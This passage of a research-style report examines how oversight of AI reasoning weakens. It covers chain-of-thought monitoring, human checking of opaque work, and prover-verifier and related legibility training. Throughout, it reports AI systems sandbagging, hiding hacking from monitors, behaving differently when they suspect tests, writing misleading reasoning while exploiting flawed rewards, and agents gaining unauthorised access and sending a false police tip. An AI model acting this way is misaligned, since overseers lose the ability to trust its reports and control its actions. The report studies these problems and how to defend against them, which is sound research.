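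The report describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors have, but says it is under significant pressure. Watching only actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which is enough when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Astra's results four months later fit this well, since monitors that saw only actions caught the attacks on the decoy server but not the sandbagging. Taylor (2026), in an informal introduction in *Loss of Oversight*, gives the personal view that oversight was still fairly decent at that point, "not great, not terrible".

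The experts disagreed about several things that bear on how long readable reasoning will last:

- They disagreed about whether designs that reason in internal states instead of text will take over. If they do, legible writing will matter much less, since the important reasoning will not be in the text. A looped model would be a step in that direction that keeps the text.
- They disagreed about how far models will come to think in concepts that people don't have, and how much this would matter. AlphaZero's chess ideas are a small example. A model could describe such an idea honestly and in good English, and the reader might still not be able to judge it.
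- They disagreed about whether it means anything when a model behaves well, or badly, in a test designed to tempt it. A model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. This became a practical problem with Astra, which mentioned the possibility of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort in tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research. Apollo therefore considered the low rate of misbehaviour it found to be weak evidence in either direction.
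- They disagreed about whether training a model to be open with its overseers would carry over to real use, since a model might learn only to appear open during training. Many nevertheless thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight as models lose the need to write out their reasoning.

### Whether Astra's alignment makes up for the loss

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline. It argues that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that other tests show Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. A model that can evade monitoring but isn't inclined to may be safer than one that can't but often misbehaves. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, both inside and outside the company.

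The evidence that Astra is well aligned depends partly on how well it can be monitored. That evidence comes from tests, and Astra often suspects that it is being tested. A model that can sandbag without detection could also behave well for as long as it thought someone was checking. OpenAI found that Astra can make its hacking less visible in a monitorability test when told to, and accepts that a misaligned model might mislead it in this way. There is no evidence that Astra has done so without being told to, but this becomes less reassuring as monitorability falls, because such behavior would be harder to detect.

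In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist says that chain-of-thought monitoring is gradually becoming less effective, and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also recalls the 2023 research that first convinced the company it could scale up training models to form their own chains of thought. This view of monitoring is notable because Pachocki helped write both the 2025 position paper and the November study, and OpenAI has invested heavily in the method.

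In Astra's system card, OpenAI commits to accepting no further loss of monitoring beyond a limit it doesn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. It is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability, and for training methods that encourage a model to be monitorable without also teaching it to hide.

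## Studies of people checking work they cannot follow

Most people who use a model never read its chain of thought. They receive a finished answer, program or proof and have to decide whether to accept it. How well they can judge it depends on their tools for checking the work and on how precisely they can say what they wanted.

### A model trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model affects the people who check its work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, was then the most popular way to finish training a chatbot. The reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict what people will approve. The two models in the study had only 7 billion parameters and are now old.

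In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the right answers in the reading task from readers who had no time limit, and they knew whether the programs were correct from a much larger set of tests.

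The reading task used two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to do the same for code, so the code reward imitated a human checker. Students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

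| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Checkers' error rate | Wrong outputs that checkers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

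Suppose that half of all programs are correct and that checkers approve 80% of the correct ones (both figures are invented). Then 27% of the approved programs would be wrong before training, and 37% would be wrong afterwards.

On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite, and its error was easy to find because it was in a small, separate function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were so hard to follow that the student relied on tests, and the program passed every test the student wrote. The students spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes in judging them.

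The programming reward depended only on whether the code passed two easy tests, so it was an outcome-only reward with a poor checker. The programs became less readable even though readability did not affect the reward.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models with a much more accurate checker that rewarded only outcomes, either the right answer or a program that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. Programmers became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, people often chose "unsure" because the arguments were unconvincing, which is unsurprising because the reward ignored the arguments.

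This is only modestly reassuring. In OpenAI's trial of checkability training, people did struggle to check the work of a model trained only for correctness. Ten students with ten minutes each are also a small sample of human checkers, and experts with more time might have caught more of the errors.

### Code that passes its tests

METR tested expert reviewers in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The SWE-bench Verified benchmark asks a model to fix a real problem in an open-source project, then grades the patch by running tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such a project, to review 296 patches from five AI models and 47 human patches that their projects had accepted in the past. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told which patches came from humans and which came from models.

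The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR counts that 68% as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing AI patches.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or were poor in quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a patch was bad than passing them was that a patch was good. The maintainers found a valid patch among the failures for only one of 27 problems.

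METR's study is mostly about poor quality, which is different from opacity. The reviewers could usually say what was wrong with a patch, which the students in the earlier experiment often could not. METR's form had no separate category for code that the reviewer could not follow, so some opaque patches may be among those rejected for quality. There were probably few, because the jobs were small (the human patches changed about 17 lines on average) and the reviewers knew the projects well.

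Quality also seems easier to improve. Better code quality was the main change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults. The models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. The study also does not show what happens when an expert has to review thousands of lines that an agent has changed at once. That reviewer may have to rely on tests, as the students did, and the maintainers' rejections show how much tests can miss.

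### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics has much better checkers. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output.

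In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable. It sends the numbers x, y and z to these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Anyone can check the other lines by hand, and the determinant takes a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

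Finding the map was far harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He therefore thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map.

Tao published a more intuitive explanation the day after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore lead to the same output. (In the formula above, the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2).)

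Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step and relies on a calculation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain in *Jacobian Conjecture* which terms appear in the counterexample, but not why they have those coefficients. People were certain of the result before they understood it, and they still don't understand all of it. Like AlphaZero's queen move, the counterexample was an unfamiliar idea that experts could learn once they had seen it, but in this case nobody had to trust the machine in the meantime.

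### A proof that nobody has read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers lie on one line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

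Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude in November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, and no paper came with it. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to finish. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that a joke and gave the length as 60,000.

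The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relates their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a week earlier:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
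- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks the steps?

Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three questions. A person who knows what the hypothesis means has to answer the first, but they only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. The code proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust a version Claude had written.

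A 940-page draft of a human-written proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, appeared at almost the same time. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. So far people can rely only on the Lean proof, although Masullo's is the only one they can read.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. That seems right, although Lean is an unusually good authority. Readers usually can't check an expert's opinion for themselves, but anyone with the code and enough computing power can repeat Lean's check, as Andrew Sutherland of MIT did by compiling the code independently.

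### Solving as a proxy for understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using the subject. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. A company that treats the solution as a benchmark can get full credit for it without any of this work.

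This resembles the complaint about outcome-only reward, except that here the company is pursuing the result and the reward is publicity. The declaration does not claim the solutions are wrong.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) says that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people. The models' solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas, but they are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary complications. Going through them carefully is slow, and mathematicians get less credit for cleaning up a discovery than for making one.

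Cohn also gives the human example of Shinichi Mochizuki, who published a purported proof of the ABC conjecture that other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand. Even if the proof is valid, it has had much less impact than one would hope. People wrote opaque proofs before models did, but models can produce them much faster.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Friedman reports that, according to the company, its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. A mathematician who needed a week to digest each manuscript would take about 14 years to get through them all. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that output on this scale will exhaust the human attention that mathematics depends on. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and DeMillo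 and Lipton think this still holds.

Not every mathematician agrees that understanding comes first. Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, sympathised with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems to those who value solving problems mainly as a means to understanding. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

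The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede take the objection further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight. By that definition, the Lean code is not a proof. This is partly a dispute about a word. Whatever one calls the code, it establishes that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now use the many results that assumed it. But they can't yet use the methods behind the code on other problems, which may matter more in the long run.

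As a remedy, Sanderson (2026) suggests in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians reward "motivated explanations" much as they have rewarded new proofs. The equivalent in training would be to base part of the reward on a reader's judgment of the explanation.

### What a checker cannot replace

Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a trusted checker instead of following the proof. This works because the theorem is an exact statement of what the proof has to establish, people can read the theorem themselves, and the proof has no other effects once they have accepted it. Few tasks that people give AI agents meet these conditions.

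Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of customers by name, and has a perfect way to check any condition they can write down. If the only condition is that the output must be in alphabetical order, an empty list will pass. If the developer also requires the output to contain the same names as the input, a program could pass and still attach the wrong address to each name or send a copy of the list to someone else. The developer can rule these out too, but only after thinking of them.

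DeMillo and Lipton consider specification one of three basic weaknesses of automated proof. It seems manageable for most mathematics, because experts can read the theorem and argue about whether it matches what they meant. It is much more serious for ordinary software. The maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that had passed every test the benchmark applied. They rejected them for breaking other code, which is a side effect, and for ignoring conventions, which are often unstated requirements.

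Overseers can limit some side effects without understanding the work. For example, a program with no network connection can't send out a customer list, however tangled its code is. This is a good reason to restrict what agents can access, but an agent that has to send email or change a live database needs some access that could do harm.

Intent is even harder to check, because it may not be visible in the result. A checker can reject a wrong answer without showing whether the model made a mistake or was sandbagging. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants right answers and can ask again, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model with tasks that no checker covers.

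### Legal accountability

Intent often matters in law as well. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise models in order to make them more capable. They point to incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

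The false tip shows why the result alone may not be enough to decide who is responsible. An agent might send one because it misunderstood its task, a web page tricked it, a user told it to, or it was trying to mislead the police. The police would receive the same message each time, but a court might want to treat the user and the developer very differently depending on the cause. A record of the agent's reasoning could help distinguish these cases and show whether the developer should have foreseen the problem.

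Some accountability is possible without such records. The law can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone intended the harm or was careless, and legislators could apply the same rule to AI agents. Victims would then be compensated even if nobody could explain what the agent had done. But the rule would not show who else was at fault or what the developer needs to fix, and it is a poor substitute for records when a court must decide whether someone deliberately used an agent to commit a crime.

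A readable record can also mislead a court if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, as GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did on some health questions. A judge who read only that reasoning could easily blame the wrong cause.

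## Trials of training models to be checkable by others

Tests, proof checkers and laws deal with opaque work after a model has produced it. Developers can also train the model to produce work that others can follow. When reward depends only on outcomes, no one but the model needs to understand its text. The remedy is to add a reader, usually a second model, whose response to the text affects the reward. Researchers have tried several versions of this since 2024, but so far only the first has had a substantial test on people.

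### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They hoped this would also make the solutions easier for people to check. They adapted the method from a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 and tried on toy yes-or-no problems.

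A verifier that accepts anything plausible is useless, so the game also trains the prover to deceive. One model plays both roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that it accepts. Two properties define success:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
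- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

No real model achieves either property perfectly, so the researchers looked for approximate versions. Checkability is a stricter standard than readability because soundness requires the reader to catch errors as well as follow the text.

The verifier gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1. Its own reward is

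verifier's reward = −½ × (error on the helpful solution) − ½ × (error on the sneaky solution)

where the error is zero only if v is 1 for a correct solution or 0 for an incorrect one. The prover's reward has to meet two conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher v must earn more. A reward of 1 + v for solutions that fit the role and 0 for the rest would do.

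Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under these rewards, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at a certain kind of equilibrium. The verifier moves first, with a strategy chosen on the assumption that the prover will respond as well as it can, and neither player can then gain by changing strategy. The sneaky prover would find and use any incorrect solution that the verifier scored above zero, so a verifier that makes no errors against it must reject every incorrect solution.

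The theorem assumes that the prover can be any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions. Such a prover can solve every problem and find every deception. A language model can do neither, and its outputs are partly random, so a real verifier has withstood only the deceptions that a particular sneaky prover found. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

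It also puts no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that ignored the working, solved the problem itself and compared answers would be sound. The helpful prover could then write gibberish like sample B ("odds h50 sqf") as long as it ended with the right number. The game can encourage clear reasoning only if the verifier is too weak to solve the problem itself.

### Rewards and training rounds

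In practice, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover reward that departs from the theory. They subtract the average verifier score from each solution's score, among solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution with a below-average score earns −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution with an above-average score earns that score if it fits the role, and minus that score if it doesn't. With invented verifier scores, the four samples from the odd-numbers question would earn:

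| Sample | Verifier score above average | Reward for helpful prover | Reward for sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear, right) | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C (clear, wrong) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (gibberish, right) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D (gibberish, wrong) | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Outcome-only reward scored A and B equally. Under this reward, A scores far higher than B, and C also scores higher than B even though its answer is wrong. This breaks the theoretical condition that a solution fitting the role must always score higher than one that does not, but it worked better in training.

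A second reward followed the theory more closely. It gave solutions that fit the prover's role the verifier's score, and all others a constant −2. Under this reward, the helpful and sneaky provers kept distinct styles, which a very small classifier could easily tell apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of finding errors.

In each round of training, the researchers first trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a prover against that verifier, with a small KL penalty. Both models restarted from their original parameters every round, so only the verifier's collection of training solutions changed between rounds. The two models trained on separate halves of the problems.

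The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool each new verifier, and its errors became subtler. In an early example, the task is to find how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after 60% are sold, and the solution includes a discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later one, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution is orderly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

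The researchers also attacked the verifiers with new sneaky provers that had no helpful role. These attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. Even so, a few such attacks can't show that a verifier is sound against every possible prover.

The verifier's size also affected the quality of the prover's solutions. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into filler. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but wrote poorly legible solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Another possible reason is that such a capable verifier relies less on the written working. Kirchner and colleagues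 also acknowledge that better training settings might have changed these results.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover with a reward only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with a limit of 45 seconds for each. They gave each person a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and didn't tell them whether their judgements were right. After leaving out four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements.

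| Solutions | How well people judged them |
|---|---|
| Original prover | Reliably told correct from incorrect |
| Prover trained only for correctness | Less accurate and slower, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve |
| Helpful prover | More accurate and faster with each round, eventually matching the original prover |
| Sneaky prover (pilot study) | Less accurate in later rounds |

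This result is the most direct evidence that outcome-only reward can make a model's work harder for people to check. The prover initially wrote like a person but stopped doing so during training, even with a small KL penalty. However, the 45-second time limit makes the result hard to generalise. A longer solution is harder to judge in that time even if every line is clear, so length may explain some of the difficulty. Someone with ten minutes might have judged the solutions from the middle of training much better, though probably not the unintelligible ones.

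The improvement for the helpful prover is encouraging because its reward did not depend on people's judgments. Training it to write solutions that a small model could check also made them easier for people to check, at least on problems that most adults could solve themselves.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. If the trend is real, errors that fool the verifier also tend to fool people. This makes the verifier a better stand-in for people, but the training also produces a model that is good at deceiving them.

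The sneaky role seems to matter. In another version of the training, the prover had no roles and its only reward was the verifier's score, much as a chatbot trained on human feedback is rewarded with a predicted approval score. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but the same flawed pilot found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions.

### The legibility tax

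The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. This shortfall is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

By itself, a loss of accuracy this large would suggest that training selects for solutions that are hard to follow, rather than drifting towards them. Solving a problem several ways probably helps a model catch its own mistakes, and a reader in a hurry may not want to see all the attempts. But the game could also have lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to legibility. The helpful prover shared its parameters with a sneaky prover that was learning to give wrong answers, and its accuracy fell towards the end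 of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sharing caused this drop.

They also think they may have overstated the legibility tax, because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text it used to convince the verifier. A mathematician would also solve fewer problems if every attempt had to be written as a publishable proof from the first line. They suggest letting one model reason without this constraint and training a second to turn the result into a clear solution. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought.

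### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first trained a solver only for correct answers, then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a version for a small verifier to check. The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky one argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the right answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

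This changes the definition of completeness. The verifier still has to accept every correct solution from the translator, but the system no longer has to solve every problem. The researchers then prove a theorem like the earlier one, and idealised in the same way, in which an equilibrium also guarantees that the translator keeps the solver's answer.

They tested the method on school mathematics, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier:

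| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell. The ordinary game reduced accuracy by about 35 points, but Kim and Lee point out that its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning first rather than from using two models.

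The researchers have shown that translation preserves accuracy, but it is less certain that translation makes the solutions more legible. The translations generally became shorter and better structured, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. However, the researchers did not test the translations on people, so only sample outputs suggest that they are easier for a person to check.

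A translation also need not show how the solver found its answer. "Faithful" here means only that the final answers match, which is a much weaker condition than faithfulness in a chain of thought. If the solver wrote sample B, the translator could replace it with sample A and earn full marks, even if the solver never paired any numbers. The translation can help a reader check whether 2500 is right, but not whether the solver copied it from a leaked file, because the translator can write the same argument either way.

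The risk is greater when the solver is wrong. In the theoretical game, the faithful translator then gets a higher reward for making the wrong answer convincing. The reward the researchers use in practice makes such a translation's score negative, but it gives −2 to any translation that the verifier finds less convincing than average. They sample four translations at a time, and the most convincing of four can be at most about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so it loses at most about 1.7 points. A convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore still scores better than an unconvincing one, and the verifier has to provide all the protection against it.

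However, an overseer can keep both the solver's chain of thought and the translation. Readers' approval did not influence the chain of thought, so a monitor can search it for misbehaviour while a person checks the translation.

### Reasoning that another model can finish

Lee and colleagues turn their test of transferability into a reward, so the second model doesn't judge the reasoning but has to use it. A smaller, fixed model, the receiver, writes one continuation of each chain of thought from a random cut between 30% and 90% of its length. The reward is

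reward = 0.1 × (1 if the model's own answer is right) + 1 × (1 if the receiver's answer is right) + formatting reward

The receiver's success therefore counts ten times as much as the model's own. Suppose the receiver needs help with the odd-numbers question. Before the formatting reward, sample A earns 1.1 because the receiver can finish it, while sample B earns only 0.1 because the receiver cannot. Sample C's slip is near the end, so the cut will usually come before it, and the receiver can then count the pairs correctly. In that case C earns 1, more than B, even though B's answer is correct and C's is wrong.

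If the receiver can solve a problem unaided, it will succeed whatever the model writes. The transfer reward then adds the same amount to every sample, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group average. The pressure for clarity therefore comes from problems that are hard for the receiver but solvable with help.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,000 mathematics problems, with the 3-billion-parameter version as the receiver. They call the method RLTR, for reinforcement learning with transferable reward. These are the percentages of correct answers, first for single answers and then for the most common answer among 64 samples:

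| Benchmark | Original, single | RLVR, single | RLTR, single | RLVR, vote of 64 | RLTR, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 67.5 |

These results show no loss of accuracy from training for legibility. RLTR even does slightly better than ordinary RLVR, though some of the differences are small. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.6 points on MATH-500 with 64 votes, but the results table gives 2.0 points for 64 votes and 3.6 for 16. A separate table gives RLVR's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 as 76.8% instead of 76.2%, which would leave RLTR only 0.2 points ahead. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.2 points there amounts to about one problem.

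Another starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave the right answer to MATH-500 problems less often after RLTR (45.0% of the time) than after RLVR (50.0%), although RLTR still did better with 64 votes. When the researchers trained the Qwen model with a Llama receiver instead of a Qwen one, its accuracy was 74.0%, below ordinary RLVR. This could mean that the reward partly favours conventions that Qwen models share, but the Llama receiver may just have been worse at mathematics.

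Late in the control run, which used ordinary RLVR with outcome-only reward, the receiver became less able to finish the model's reasoning, while the model's own accuracy stayed about the same. This happened within only 150 steps. The theory predicted such a decline if models overfit their reasoning to themselves. RLTR prevented it without reducing the Qwen model's accuracy, which suggests that the decline came from drift rather than selection.

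Lee and colleagues did not measure whether people found the reasoning easier to read. They print one pair of correct solutions, and only the RLVR version misdescribes the range of a variable, but a single pair is weak evidence. RLTR also made very short openings more useful to the receiver. A clearer plan would have this effect, but so would stating the answer in the first few lines, which the reward does not penalize.

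The extra model adds only about 7% to the computation for each training step, and the Qwen model reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 2.5 times fewer steps than with RLVR.

### Reasoning that predicts the answer

A model's reasoning can be readable and still have little to do with its output. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by rewarding mutual information, which here measures how much easier the output is to predict from the question and the reasoning together than from the question alone.

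The model samples 16 responses to a question. For each one, the researchers calculate

score = ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of the same output after each of the 16 chains)

They then adjust the score for the output's length, scale it and cap it. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the score before these adjustments is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after each of the four chains, the score is zero, because the reasoning made no difference. The causal-importance reward of Yu and colleagues serves a similar purpose, but it compares a chain with shorter versions of itself.

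According to the theory behind the method, a monitor gains nothing by reading a chain that carries no information about the output. Even an ideal monitor's gain in accuracy is at most √(2I), where I is the information the chain carries about the behaviour in question, so 0.02 units of information can add at most 20 percentage points. A chain can also carry information about the output without helping the monitor. It might reveal which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats, or it might reveal the cheating in a code that the monitor can't read.

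Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In the first, a program had to pass two visible tests but did not have to pass a hidden one. In the second, a mathematics checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into the proof language Lean, and any statement that compiled was rewarded, even a trivial one. The models had 7 billion parameters, and a monitor of the same size read the question and the reasoning.

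Rewarding task success alone made the models' reasoning misleading on the mathematics and Lean tasks. The models wrote what looked like honest work, often with correct steps, and then exploited the flaw. Adding a reward for passing the monitor made the reasoning more misleading on all three tasks. For example, a model trained with this added reward worked out an answer of 1/2 to a question about melting snowballs, but gave −50 as its final answer.

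That trick earns no reward for mutual information, because −50 is just as likely after any other chain. When the researchers added the new reward to the other two, the model reasoned to 1/2 and answered 1/2. This was also wrong, since the correct answer was 1/5, but an overseer could see where it came from. The new reward eliminated cheating on the programming task, prevented it from emerging in mathematics and reduced it in Lean.

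The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini grade the reasoning on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues. The coverage scores were:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task success and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Both, with mutual information | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every run, so the text was easy to read, but much of it left out the steps that mattered. Coverage scores can also be misleading. In mathematics, the coverage score was the same with and without the new reward, even though the model was fooling its monitor without it.

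### Training on mutual information alone

In a longer version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues use the reward in a separate training stage, with no reward for task success and no monitor. A penalty discourages large changes in what the model outputs after a given chain of thought.

Training GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty cut its average reasoning on science questions from 1,221 tokens to 316. Accuracy and legibility barely changed, but coverage fell from 89% to 74% of full marks. In this case, the penalty led the model to leave out steps rather than write in shorthand. Training on mutual information then restored much of the coverage without lowering accuracy, but it made the reasoning longer. Coverage rose to 86% at an average of 886 tokens, or to 81% at 448 tokens with a stronger penalty on output changes.

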